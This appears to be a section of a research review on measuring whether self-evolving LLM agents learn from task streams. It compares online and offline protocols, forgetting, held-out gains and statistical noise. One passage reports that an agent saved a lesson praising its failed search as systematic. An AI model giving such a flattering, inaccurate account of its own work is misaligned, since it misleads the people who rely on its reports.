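A-Mem made GPT-5.4 much worse at customer support in some task orders and much better in others, with scores ranging from 12% to 84%. Chance on 50 separate tasks can't explain that range, since the standard error of each score is at most about 7 points. A more likely cause is that a lesson from an early task affects every task after it. Each order ran only once, so we can't tell whether the order determined which lesson the agent learned or whether the agent learned it by chance.

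The design contains one accidental repeat. Sequential streams always start with AppWorld, so the agent attempts those 50 tasks in the same order and with the same empty memory as in a single-benchmark stream. Any difference between the two AppWorld scores must be chance. Gemini with the harness method scored 36% in one and 43% in the other, so a 7-point difference between two cells is weak evidence of a real effect.

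Averaging over many cells removes much of this noise, but not enough to rank the three kinds of stream. Yan and colleagues report average gains of 1.37 ± 0.80, 0.75 ± 0.48 and 0.90 ± 0.34 points, and these ranges overlap. The sequential streams always present the six benchmarks in the same order, so a different order might change the average. The safest conclusion is that these methods gave small average gains without ground truth, but that a company that deployed one of them on a single stream could have ended up far above or below its baseline.

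### Interference and forgetting

When a stream changes from one kind of task to another, lessons from old tasks may make a learning agent worse at a kind it has not seen before, which is called interference. Lessons from new tasks may also displace what the agent learned about old ones, which is called forgetting.

*Continual Learning Bench* includes changes of this kind. For example, a migration changes the database after question 20, and the poker agent faces new opponents and then some of the old ones again. Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain into two parts that sum to the whole. The "stability" part comes from the first task of the stream and the first task after each change, when the agent can rely only on what it already knows. The "plasticity" part comes from all the other tasks, when the agent has had a chance to learn about the new conditions.

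Sonnet's notepad had the largest stability part, while plain history and Claude Code had the largest plasticity parts. ACE had almost no stability part, so nearly all of its small gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. However, the stability part depends on very few tasks: in the database stream it comes from two of the 40, and even perfect scores on both would add only about 6 percentage points to the normalised gain.

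*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) measures forgetting more directly. Each stream is divided into blocks of 50 tasks, and all the tasks in a block come from one group, such as questions about a particular database. The agent, which runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, finds out after each task whether it succeeded. After each block, the experimenters freeze the agent and test it on separate tasks from every group in the stream.

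If A(t, k) is the agent's accuracy on group k after t tasks, B(k) is its accuracy before any learning, e(k) is the point where the group's own block ends, and T is the end of the stream, then

- plasticity = A(e(k), k) − B(k)
- forgetting = A(e(k), k) − A(T, k), or zero if accuracy has risen

Interference is the average drop below B(k) in the tests before the group's block begins, again counting any rise as zero. The table shows averages over four streams, in percentage points.

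| Method | Plasticity | Interference plus forgetting | Gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

GEPA rewrites one prompt that applies to every task. ReasoningBank retrieves the single most similar memory. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the agent's code. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the methods that learn the most also disturb other groups the most.

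Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions, since an agent that has learned nothing in a block has nothing to forget. Counting only drops also makes random variation look like losses. Before any learning, the agent's accuracy on the same Formula 1 database ranged from 50.7% to 52.5% across streams, so a loss of one or two points may not be real. GEPA lost the most but still had the largest gain at the end.

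The largest losses are clearly real, and the agents' records show how they happened. In one stream, the first group of tasks leaves out information that the agent needs, so it should ask the user. The second group has the same tools and similar wording but includes all the information, and unnecessary questions count against the agent. After the first group, GEPA's agent asked for clarification in 30% of test attempts on that group's tasks, and its accuracy on them was 15.5 points above where it started. By the end of the second group, GEPA had replaced the instruction to ask with an instruction to act. The agent then asked in only 11% of attempts on the first group's tasks, and its accuracy gain on them had dropped to 2.5 points.

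ReasoningBank keeps its old memories, but it lost 8 points on the same group because it often retrieved the wrong ones. By the end, 52% of the test attempts from the first group retrieved a memory from the second. The requests in the two groups are so alike that text similarity can't separate them.

Interference occurred even between unrelated tasks. After two blocks of database questions, GEPA's prompt included instructions to explore files and test queries. The agent's accuracy on the function-calling tasks with missing information was then 6.8 points lower than before it had learned anything.

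Chen and colleagues shuffled the groups together on their longest stream, which could prevent forgetting because the agent keeps meeting every kind of task. The effect depended on the method. The table compares it with the corresponding gains from *AgentStream*, which come from different tasks and from the agent's first attempts within the stream.

| Method | Gain with tasks in blocks | Gain with tasks mixed | Study |
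|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +5.8 | +0.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| ACE | +2.26 | −1.26 | Yan and colleagues |
| ReasoningBank | +2.8 | +2.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| ReasoningBank | +0.46 | +1.79 | Yan and colleagues |
| Meta-Harness | +0.8 | +1.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| Harness | −0.86 | +1.01 | Yan and colleagues |

GEPA and ACE put all their lessons into one text that the agent reads on every task, and both did much worse on mixed streams. ReasoningBank selects a memory for each task and was affected less. The shared text plausibly explains this difference, and two independent studies also suggest this. But the harness methods also share a prompt across tasks, and they did better on mixed streams, so a shared prompt can't be the whole explanation.

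### Tests of newer models

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 include newer, stronger models than those in *AgentStream*, but neither measures gain cleanly.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels, and GPT-5.6-Sol passed 33.2%. Across 17 systems, the median improvement from feedback and a second attempt was 5.3 points. This improvement combines the benefit of a retry with whatever the feedback teaches the agent for later levels. It doesn't measure the gain over a stateless baseline, because the agents carry their memory forward with or without the feedback and second attempt.

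*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to isolating learning. It tests GPT-6.1 Terra, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, running each agent in three conditions. "Reset" wipes the agent's files and memory before every task. "Frozen" keeps them but turns off the step in which the agent updates itself after a task. "Evolving" keeps them and allows the updates. The frozen condition makes it possible to distinguish an agent that learns from one that merely finds its old files, which an ordinary stateless baseline can't do.

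The difference matters for two agent programs running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives their average scores out of 100 on 181 tasks that depend on remembering facts and rules.

| Agent program | Reset | Frozen | Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 66.1 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Prime Agent | 61.7 | 70.8 | 64.1 |

Hermes and Prime Agent both scored higher in the evolving condition than in the reset condition. Most of Hermes's improvement came from the updates, but Prime Agent gained 9.1 points from keeping its state and lost 6.7 when it was also allowed to update itself. Comparing only the evolving and reset conditions would have shown Prime Agent's net gain of 2.4 points but not the loss from updating.

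These numbers are provisional. Chen and colleagues have no repeated runs to estimate chance variation, and some runs used different versions of the software. They also score an agent's last submission on each task, which may follow feedback on an earlier submission, so the scores include some successful retries. Some tasks also require a rule that the agent received only in an earlier task. An agent that has been reset no longer has that rule, so on those tasks even a simple record of the conversation would produce a gain.

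## Testing a stream learner on tasks outside its stream

A stream score covers only the tasks in the stream. To find out whether an agent's lessons also help with other tasks, experimenters can pause the stream at intervals and test a frozen copy of the agent, as Chen and colleagues did to measure forgetting. The agent learns online, and each pause adds the last step of an offline test:

```
reserve some tasks, and put the rest in the stream
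test the initial state on the reserved tasks
for each task in the stream:
    attempt it, score the attempt, then learn from it
    at set points (checkpoints):
        copy the learned state and switch off updates
        run the copy on every reserved task
        discard the copy and its records
```

The experimenters need to reserve the tasks before the stream begins, or the agent may already have learned from them. Every copy attempts the same reserved tasks, so a change in performance between two checkpoints can't come from easier or harder tasks. As in any offline test, the agent can't keep anything it discovers during these runs.

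The held-out gain is H(t) − H(0), where H(t) is the agent's score on the reserved tasks after t stream tasks. If the agent starts with an empty memory, H(0) is the stateless baseline's score on the reserved tasks.

Leaving out H(0) can make a loss look like a success. *Is One Score Enough?* tests G-Memory, which links past tasks and general insights in a graph, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Without memory, the model solved 52.9% of the stream and 75.0% of the reserved tasks, so the reserved tasks were easier. With G-Memory, the same model solved 62.9% of the stream and 70.8% of the reserved tasks, a gain of 10.0 points on the stream and a loss of 4.2 on the reserved tasks. The G-Memory scores alone would suggest that its lessons work even better on new tasks.

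### A rise and fall along the stream

A test at the end of the stream can miss something the agent learned and then lost. *Is One Score Enough?* traces an example through a stream of 873 engineering questions. The method is ExpeL-MT, a version of ExpeL that makes up to three attempts at each stream task and condenses what it learns into at most 20 rules. One reserved question is about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe. The table shows how Qwen3-8B answered it at nine checkpoints.

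| Stream tasks completed | Rules about heat or steam | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 5 | Correct |
| 194 | 6 | Wrong |
| 291 | 4 | Correct |
| 388 | 3 | Correct |
| 485 | 1 | Correct |
| 582 | 0 | Wrong |
| 679 | 0 | Wrong |
| 776 | 0 | Wrong |
| 873 | 0 | Wrong |

The stream began with thermodynamics and later moved to electrical engineering, and new rules replaced the old ones. The experimenters chose this question because it showed the pattern. The model also got it wrong when it had six relevant rules, the most at any checkpoint. But the experimenters report a similar early rise and gradual decline over all 96 reserved engineering questions.

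To summarise such a curve, they fit a straight line to the held-out scores, with position in the stream running from 0 to 1, and call its slope the trend. For ExpeL-MT on engineering, the trend is −0.095, a fall of 9.5 points over the stream, but the final score of 54.2% is still above the model's 50.0% without memory.

The trend can also mislead, because the line starts after the first update and leaves out the initial score, H(0). On ALFWorld, ExpeL-MT has a trend of +22 points but a final score of 62.5%, compared with 75.0% without memory. The memory seems to have lowered the score early and then recovered part of the loss. A rise followed by an equal fall can also produce a trend of zero. Readers therefore need the whole curve, including H(0).

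Such curves are expensive. Testing 96 questions at the start and at nine checkpoints takes 960 attempts, more than the stream itself.

### Gains that stay in the stream

*Is One Score Enough?* compares eight memory methods on six sets of tasks. The agent must write short Python functions in HumanEval, solve mathematics problems in MATH500, and find the right call to a machine-learning library in APIBench. Two more sets contain multiple-choice questions in engineering and physics. Only the sixth, ALFWorld, requires a series of actions, and only four of the methods ran on it.

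Three of the methods simply show the model old tasks: the last three, the last ten, or the three most similar. The others are Agent Workflow Memory, G-Memory, a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, ExpeL-MT, and ExpeL-ST, which makes only one attempt per task. The table shows their average gains over Qwen3-8B without memory, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Number in stream | Number reserved | Average stream gain | Average held-out gain |
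|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 132 | 32 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 280 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| APIBench | 911 | 120 | +7.2 | −2.4 |
| Engineering | 873 | 96 | +3.6 | +4.4 |
| Physics | 1,170 | 129 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | 140 | 24 | +10.3 | −12.5 |

Memory raised the stream score in 39 of the 44 combinations of method and task set. At the end of the stream, it raised the held-out score in only 18, lowered it in 20 and left it unchanged in six. Engineering was the exception, as all eight methods ended above the baseline on the held-out questions.

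ALFWorld has only 24 reserved tasks, so its dramatic-looking losses amount to between one and four tasks. APIBench has more tasks and shows the contrast more clearly. The scores for each method are below in percent, with the gain in brackets.

| Method | APIBench stream | APIBench reserved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Last ten tasks | 64.3 (−0.2) | 54.2 (−13.6) |
| Last three tasks | 63.9 (−0.6) | 67.5 (−0.3) |
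| Three most similar tasks | 67.0 (+2.5) | 61.7 (−6.1) |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 71.4 (+6.9) | 67.5 (−0.3) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.9 (+9.4) | 65.0 (−2.8) |
| G-Memory | 80.8 (+16.3) | 67.5 (−0.3) |
| ExpeL-ST | 70.6 (+6.1) | 66.7 (−1.1) |
| ExpeL-MT | 82.0 (+17.5) | 73.3 (+5.5) |

Seven of the eight methods scored below the baseline on the reserved tasks, but three of them by less than one task. The stronger evidence is that G-Memory's 16-point gain disappeared.

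Some of the gap comes from how the two tests work. ExpeL-MT has three attempts at each stream task but only one at each reserved task, which probably explains much of the difference between its stream gain and ExpeL-ST's. Freezing also changes what some methods do. If an agent sees its last ten tasks, that set changes as the stream continues, but its frozen copy sees the same ten for every reserved task, even if they are irrelevant.

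A harder test applied the memories from the MATH500 stream to physics questions and to two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME scores improved slightly and inconsistently, and the physics scores stayed below the baseline. The change of subject can't fully explain the physics result, because six of the eight memories built from physics questions also ended below the baseline on held-out physics questions.

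These experiments used one task order per dataset, and the held-out scores above are for one small model. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDisco*, got very different results on ALFWorld with GPT-5-mini and a stream of 3,553 tasks. They froze each final memory and tested it on 140 new tasks. They also tested agents on database tasks, with 361 in the stream and 139 held out. Their method, EvoDisco, learns when to merge, split or reconnect memories. The table shows gains over the agent without memory.

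| Method | ALFWorld stream | ALFWorld reserved | Database stream | Database reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG (retrieves similar notes) | +4.1 | +17.1 | −7.2 | −12.2 |
| Self-RAG (also filters them) | −0.7 | +10.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Mem0 | +1.3 | +5.0 | −2.2 | +1.4 |
| MemP (stores procedures) | +12.2 | +22.8 | −5.0 | −11.5 |
| MemRL (ranks notes by usefulness) | +4.6 | +17.8 | −4.4 | −10.8 |
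| EvoDisco | +21.0 | +35.7 | +0.3 | +2.2 |

On ALFWorld, every method gained more on the reserved tasks than on the stream. One likely reason is that only the stream score includes early tasks, when the memory was nearly empty. For the same reason, a harmful memory can lower scores more on the reserved tasks than on the stream, as may have happened with three methods on the database tasks. A stream score can therefore understate or overstate the value of a finished memory.

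### Repairing a failure without learning to avoid the next one

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* measures a lesson's effect on the task it came from separately from its effect on other tasks. The agents begin with no experience and learn only from failures. Before building a stream, the experimenters run the model three times without memory on each candidate task and keep only the tasks it fails every time.

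The agents get no verdicts or correct answers. The experimenters use the grader to select failed attempts for the component that writes the lessons, but they don't tell that component that the attempts failed.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Intended stream length | Reserved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 200 | 134 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified | Customer service | 50 | 100 |
| WebArena-Verified | Four websites, tested separately | 30 per site | 27 to 47 per site |
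| WebShop | Online shopping | 80 | 80 |

The study covers ten models and three methods. ReasoningBank writes memories, SkillOpt edits a skill, and Evo-Harness revises a set of general strategies and specific procedures.

To measure repair, the experimenters freeze the agent after each update and give it one more attempt at the tasks that led to that update. The recovery rate is the share of these attempts that succeed. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, they average the scores instead. They measure generalisation by testing frozen copies of the agent, including one of its initial state, on the reserved tasks.

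Agents repaired some failures on all four benchmarks, but their held-out scores rarely improved for long and sometimes fell. On WebArena-Verified, the recovery rate with ReasoningBank ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, and most held-out scores ended at or below where they started. The table gives examples from the two web benchmarks, with success rates for WebArena-Verified and average scores out of 100 for WebShop.

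| Setting | Model and method | Held-out score before | Held-out score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, forum | Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| WebArena, forum | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| WebArena, shop administration | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | 27.4 | 27.7 |
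| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The forum has only 27 reserved tasks, so the drop from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks. In a longer test over 800 ALFWorld tasks, three models kept repairing some failures but showed no sustained gain on held-out tasks.

Luck may also account for part of the recovery rate. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing all three preliminary runs and the first attempt in the stream. It then has a 10% chance of succeeding on the retry, even if it has learned nothing. A second retry without the new lesson would show how much of the recovery is due to learning.

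#### Delaying trust in a lesson

SkillOpt's held-out scores fluctuated less than those of the other two methods, perhaps because it keeps only edits that pass its validation check. In some WebShop runs, no edit passed. The check depends on the grader, even though the agent never sees the validation scores.

StepLearn needs no separate validation set because each new rule predicts an observable effect, such as a change of page, that later attempts can confirm. But its scores from repeated passes over the same tasks can't show whether the confirmed rules also help on held-out tasks.

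#### Learning from successes

The experimenters also relaxed the restrictions in tests with Qwen3.5-27B. Giving the agent the grader's feedback, or up to 20 extra turns to investigate a failure, raised held-out scores a little. Learning from successful attempts helped more and gave the highest final held-out scores on all four WebArena sites.

A success shows a complete sequence of actions that works, while after a failure the agent has to work out what it should have done. But the two streams contained different tasks. The successful attempts came from tasks the model had solved in all three preliminary runs, so their lessons may have transferred better partly because those tasks were more like the reserved ones.

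### Explanations for the gap

When an agent improves on its stream but not on reserved tasks, it may have stored answers, written lessons that are too specific, or learned from tasks of a different kind than the reserved ones. The gap may also be due to noise.

#### Stored answers

If the agent is only reusing old answers to nearly identical tasks, a program that copies the closest stored answer should do about as well as the agent, and the agent's gain should disappear on tasks with no near-copy among those it learned from.

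In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on their own agent, which translates database code from Oracle's dialect to PostgreSQL's. They froze the agent after each of seven training batches and ran it on the same 367 held-out items. Its average agreement with the reference examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.141 to 0.155, which looked like learning.

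But 72% of the held-out items had the same reference as a training item. On the other 103, the gain from memory fell from 0.015 to 0.002. A program with no language model, which copied the reference from the most similar training item, scored 0.222, while no version of the agent scored above 0.163. When Grynets and colleagues re-split the items so that training and held-out items shared no references, the copying program's score dropped to 0.119 and memory had no clear effect.

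The agent's records also suggest that the curve rose because of two specific changes, not because the agent accumulated a growing store of useful knowledge. The curve rose after the fifth batch, when the agent switched to a new prompting strategy for every item. It rose again after the seventh, when the agent first had a verified example, which it used for 356 of the 367 items.

#### Lessons tied to one case

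A lesson may be correct but too specific to help on other tasks. It should then help when the agent retries the original task but not when it attempts a new one.

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, people first checked the lessons that agents saved, and found that many were wrong. On ALFWorld, 41% of the updates that Qwen3.5-27B made with ReasoningBank credited something that had contributed to the failure. In one case, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In the lesson it saved, the agent praised its search as systematic.

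The experimenters then kept only the lessons that people had verified. In all five combinations of model, method and benchmark, the agent repaired slightly more of its original failures. But in four of the five, its held-out score was no better than with no lessons. Even with the errors removed, the lessons were still tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Some updates don't help even with the original task. *Is One Score Enough?* retests each stream task immediately after the agent has learned from it, and the improvement is often below 5 points. An agent that still can't solve the task has failed to learn anything useful from it, rather than overfitted to it.

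#### Noise

If a gap is due to chance, it should shrink or change direction when the experimenters repeat the test. They need to repeat the stream as well as the frozen tests, because retesting one memory that happened to turn out badly only gives a more precise score for that memory.

Paired runs can also show whether a particular lesson is harmful. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a test that removes one entry from a frozen state and compares the complete and reduced versions on later tasks, with five random seeds. On a stream of 40 database tasks, the experimenters freeze the state after task 30 and compare the two versions on the last ten, which gives 50 pairs per entry. If removing an entry consistently raises the score, the entry is harmful. If the score rises with some seeds and falls with others, the difference may be due to chance.

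#### A different kind of task

Good lessons can also fail to help because the reserved tasks require something the lessons don't cover. To test for this, experimenters can reserve two sets of tasks, one drawn at random from the same source as the stream and one from elsewhere. If the mismatch is the cause, the agent should improve on the first set but not on the second.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, found this pattern in agents that revise their harness, the program that manages a model's context and tools. After learning on one set of tasks, the agents gained 2.75 to 6.41 points on held-out tasks from the same source in all six settings. But on a new collection of datasets, one revised harness for classifying text scored 72.92, while the harness it started from scored 75.72.

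The repair study has a similar mismatch. Its streams contain only tasks the model repeatedly failed, while its reserved sets also include tasks the model can already solve. A lesson from a hard task, such as "check every container before moving on", may make the agent waste steps on an easy one. Reporting the reserved-set results separately for tasks the initial agent solved and tasks it failed would show whether the lessons help with hard tasks at the expense of easy ones.

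### When the workload repeats itself

An agent that serves one recurring workload may not need lessons that work elsewhere. If customers of the outdoor shop keep asking for the same few products, an agent that remembers where to find those products is useful even if it has learned nothing about shops in general. *Is One Score Enough?* says the right measure depends on the agent's use, and suggests that performance along the stream may matter more for an interactive agent than for a long-term reasoning assistant.

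How much a company benefits from memory depends on how often requests repeat. Suppose memory raises the shopping agent's success rate by 30 points on repeated requests and lowers it by 4 points on new ones. If half of all requests are repeats, the overall gain is 13 points. If only one in ten is a repeat, the agent does slightly worse than it would without memory. It breaks even when about 12% of requests are repeats.

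The company can still use frozen tests, but it should reserve a random sample of real requests for them, including repeats, instead of using unfamiliar tasks. It shouldn't assume memory will help just because the work is similar from day to day. The database tasks that Liu and colleagues used share the same tables, so a query from one task can help with another, but three of the six memory methods lowered the held-out score by more than 10 points.

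## Running both protocols on the same method

When a paper reports both an offline and an online score for one method, the difference between them usually can't show whether the method learns better from a training set or on the job, because other things change along with the protocol.

### What changes along with the protocol

| | Typical offline test | Typical online test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks | A training set | The test tasks themselves |
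| Number of learning tasks | The size of the training set | None at first, then one more after each task |
| Passes over them | Often several | One |
| Feedback | Often correct answers or human demonstrations | Often execution feedback or self-judgment |
| Compute for learning | As much as the experimenters allow | Usually one round of updates per task |
| What the score covers | The finished learned state | Every state along the way |

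Extra passes, labels and a finished state all favour the offline score, but the source of the learning tasks favours the online score because an online agent practises on the same kind of task it will face next.

Sometimes the two protocols also score different tasks, so gains over the agent without memory are more informative than raw scores. When Liu and colleagues ran EvoDisco on system-administration tasks, it solved 74.0% of the 350 tasks in the stream and, once frozen, 77.3% of 150 reserved tasks. But its gain was 6.3 points on the stream and 4.6 on the reserved tasks. There are too few tasks to tell which gain is really larger.

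### An average along the curve and a score at its end

Even if everything else is equal, only the online score includes the agent's early mistakes. A learning curve shows how much they matter. Suppose an agent's chance of solving a task after t earlier tasks is

p(t) = 0.60 − 0.20 e^(−t/50)

The agent starts at 40%, approaches 60%, and closes about 63% of the remaining distance every 50 tasks. Its average over a stream of N tasks is approximately

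0.60 − 0.20 × (50/N) × (1 − e^(−N/50))

| Stream length | Online average | Success rate of the final state |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 43.5% | 46.6% |
| 100 tasks | 51.4% | 57.3% |
| 400 tasks | 57.5% | 60.0% |

After 100 tasks, the online test shows a gain of 11 points over the 40% baseline, and a frozen test of the final state would show 17. The online score also rises by 6 points when the stream grows from 100 tasks to 400, although the agent learns no faster.

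This is because the agent loses a roughly fixed number of successes while learning. Over a long stream, it solves about 10 fewer tasks (0.20 × 50) than it would have at a 60% success rate from the start. Ten tasks are 2.5% of a 400-task stream but a much larger share of a short one.

The choice of protocol can reverse the ranking of two methods. A slower learner might also start at 40% but approach 65%, with a success rate of 0.65 − 0.25 e^(−t/150) after t tasks. Over 400 tasks it averages 56.3%, slightly below the faster learner's 57.5%. If experimenters then froze both agents and tested them, the slower learner would score higher, at 63.3% to the faster learner's 60.0%.

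An online score for only the last part of a stream better reflects the agent's final state. EvoDisco solved 77.7% of its whole ALFWorld stream but 82.4% of the last fifth. Liu and colleagues point out that the last fifth contains different tasks, so we can't tell from this rise alone how much a larger memory helped.

### ACE on AppWorld

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE, the playbook method, under both protocols on AppWorld. The table combines their main results with a later comparison of variants. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the mean of the other four.

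| Condition | Normal tasks | Normal scenarios | Challenge tasks | Challenge scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless baseline | 63.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 21.6 | 42.4 |
| ACE offline, labels, up to five passes | 76.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| ACE offline, labels, one pass | 72.0 | 60.7 | 54.9 | 39.6 | 56.8 |
| ACE offline, no labels, up to five passes | 75.0 | 64.3 | 54.4 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
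| ACE online, no labels, empty playbook | 67.9 | 51.8 | 61.4 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
| ACE online, no labels, warm start | 69.6 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 48.9 | 59.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet online, no labels | 65.5 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 30.8 | 51.9 |

With an empty playbook, ACE averaged 56.1 in the online test, 1.1 points below its offline result without labels. The main results give a higher online average of 59.5, 2.3 points above the same offline result, but all five figures in that row are identical to those of a variant with a warm start, in which the agent began the stream with a playbook it had already learned offline.

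The warm start also affects comparisons with other systems. ACE's lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet is 7.6 points with it and 4.2 without it. Zhang and colleagues report that online ACE beat IBM CUGA, then the top system on AppWorld's leaderboard, by 8.4 points in task completion and 0.7 in scenario completion on the challenge split. If ACE had started from an empty playbook, it would have led by 3.8 points on tasks and trailed by 5.0 on scenarios. They describe CUGA as only a rough reference.

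#### A different winner on each split

The offline agent has the higher average, 57.2 against 56.1, but it led only on normal tasks. It completed 75.0% of them, while the online agent with an empty playbook completed 67.9%, a difference of 12 tasks out of 168. On challenge tasks, the online agent led by 61.4% to 54.4%, or 29 tasks out of 417. If every task counted equally, the online agent would lead overall, with 63.3% of all tasks completed against 60.3%. The published average favours the offline agent partly because it gives the smaller normal split as much weight as the challenge split.

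If tasks are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points on the normal split and 3.4 on the challenge split. The offline lead is therefore about 1.4 standard errors and the online lead about two. The three variants of each scenario are not independent, which makes both results less certain, but testing both agents on the same tasks makes them more certain.

If the reversal is real, the number of passes probably explains much of the offline lead on normal tasks. On those tasks, the extra passes added 4.2 points when labels were used, and removing the labels lowered the score by 1.2 points. No offline run used one pass without labels, but subtracting both effects gives an estimated score of about 70.8%, which would reduce the offline lead from 7.1 points to 2.9. On challenge tasks, the same calculation gives 52.0%, which would make the online lead larger.

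The online lead on challenge tasks is consistent with a difference between the training and test tasks. No training task involves Amazon or Gmail, so an offline playbook can't contain lessons about either, while an online agent can write some after its first few tasks. The warm-start run supports this explanation. If it began with the playbook from the unlabelled offline run, then continuing to learn raised the score on challenge tasks from 54.4% to 66.0%. On normal tasks, where training had already covered the apps, it lowered the score from 75.0% to 69.6%, a drop of nine tasks that may be due to chance.

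Stream length matters too, but probably less. An agent that started each split with an empty playbook and learned along the invented curve above would average 54.3% over 168 tasks and 57.6% over 417. A state frozen after 90 training tasks would score 56.7%, so the online agent would lead by only about one point on the longer stream, far short of seven.

Experimenters could test these explanations in two ways. They could stop the challenge stream after 168 tasks, or they could train an offline agent on some challenge scenarios and test it on others. If the shift is the main cause, the online agent should keep most of its lead in the first test and lose most of it in the second.

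### Agent Workflow Memory on Mind2Web

An earlier experiment shows a similar pattern across three levels of difference from the training tasks. In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory on Mind2Web with GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the agent chose both the right page element and the right action.

| Test tasks | MindAct, without workflows | Offline | Online | Online minus offline |
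|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 36.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 | −1.5 |
| New websites | 30.1 | 33.7 | 33.9 | +0.2 |
| New domains | 18.6 | 32.6 | 35.5 | +2.9 |

The further the test tasks are from the training tasks, the better the online agent does relative to the offline one. Wang and colleagues explain that online workflows come from the test tasks, so a gap between training and test can't affect them. Such a gap can exist even within one website, as when the training tasks cover buying things on Amazon and a test task asks the agent to apply for a job there.

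The differences are small, though. If step success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 30 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points on the 252 new tasks and 1.4 points on the 912 tasks in new domains. Only the difference in new domains is then larger than chance would usually produce.

The feedback also differs between the protocols, since the offline agent has human demonstrations and the online agent has only its own attempts. In new domains, the offline agent is also handicapped by receiving workflows chosen at random from all the training domains. Its step success is still 32.6%, compared with 18.6% for MindAct, which is a surprisingly large gain for randomly chosen workflows. Part of that gain may come from differences between the agent programs, since MindAct is another team's agent rather than Agent Workflow Memory with an empty memory.

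*Learning from Others, Acting for You* helps separate the effect of evidence quality from the effect of the protocol. Hu and colleagues tested their memory system, ShareMem, on 252 Mind2Web tasks with Qwen 3.6-27B. Twenty simulated users each have their own agent, and the agents share what they learn. In one offline experiment, the agents learned from human demonstrations of the 1,009 training tasks. In another, they learned from an agent's recorded attempts at the same tasks, including its mistakes.

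| What the agents learned from | Step success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% |
| Offline, human demonstrations | 46.6% |
| Offline, an agent's own attempts | 40.7% |
| Online from an empty memory, own attempts | 37.8% to 39.0% |

Replacing human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, under the same offline protocol, lowered the score by 5.9 points. Switching from there to the online test lowered it by another 1.7 to 3.0 points. The change from demonstrations to the agent's own attempts therefore accounted for about two thirds to three quarters of the gap between the usual offline test and the online one.

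The remainder isn't due only to the protocol either. The offline agents had 1,009 learning tasks and the online agents at most 252. The online agents also stored an attempt only if its step success reached a threshold, and measuring step success requires knowing the correct actions. The range in the table comes from varying that threshold between 50% and 99.9%. The agents stored an average of 34 attempts at the strictest threshold and 192 at the loosest, and did worse at both than at thresholds in between.

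### Nine tasks in MemTools

In *MemTools*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that separates a memory system from the protocol used to test it, so researchers can change one and keep the other. In July 2026, they demonstrated it by running Agent Workflow Memory with identical components in two modes on ALFWorld, the household simulation. The system succeeded on 40.30% of the tasks in batch mode, which processes the recorded attempts together, and 33.58% in stream mode, which adds to the memory between tasks. They attribute the drop entirely to the timing of memory formation.

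Their results don't include the number of test tasks, but it can be inferred from the percentages. *ALFWorld* (2020) has one test set of 140 tasks in familiar rooms and another of 134 in new rooms. Both scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 134 (54 and 45) but not out of 140, so they differ by nine tasks.

For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is

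√(0.403 × 0.597 / 134 + 0.336 × 0.664 / 134) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 percentage points. The observed difference of 6.7 points is only 1.1 standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +18 points.

If both modes used the same 134 tasks, a paired test would be more sensitive because it counts only the tasks on which one mode succeeds and the other fails. The difference would still be significant at the 5% level only if there were at most 17 such tasks, with batch mode succeeding on 13 and stream mode on 4. Two agents with different memories would probably have different results on more than 17 tasks. With independent samples, reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 800 tasks in each mode.

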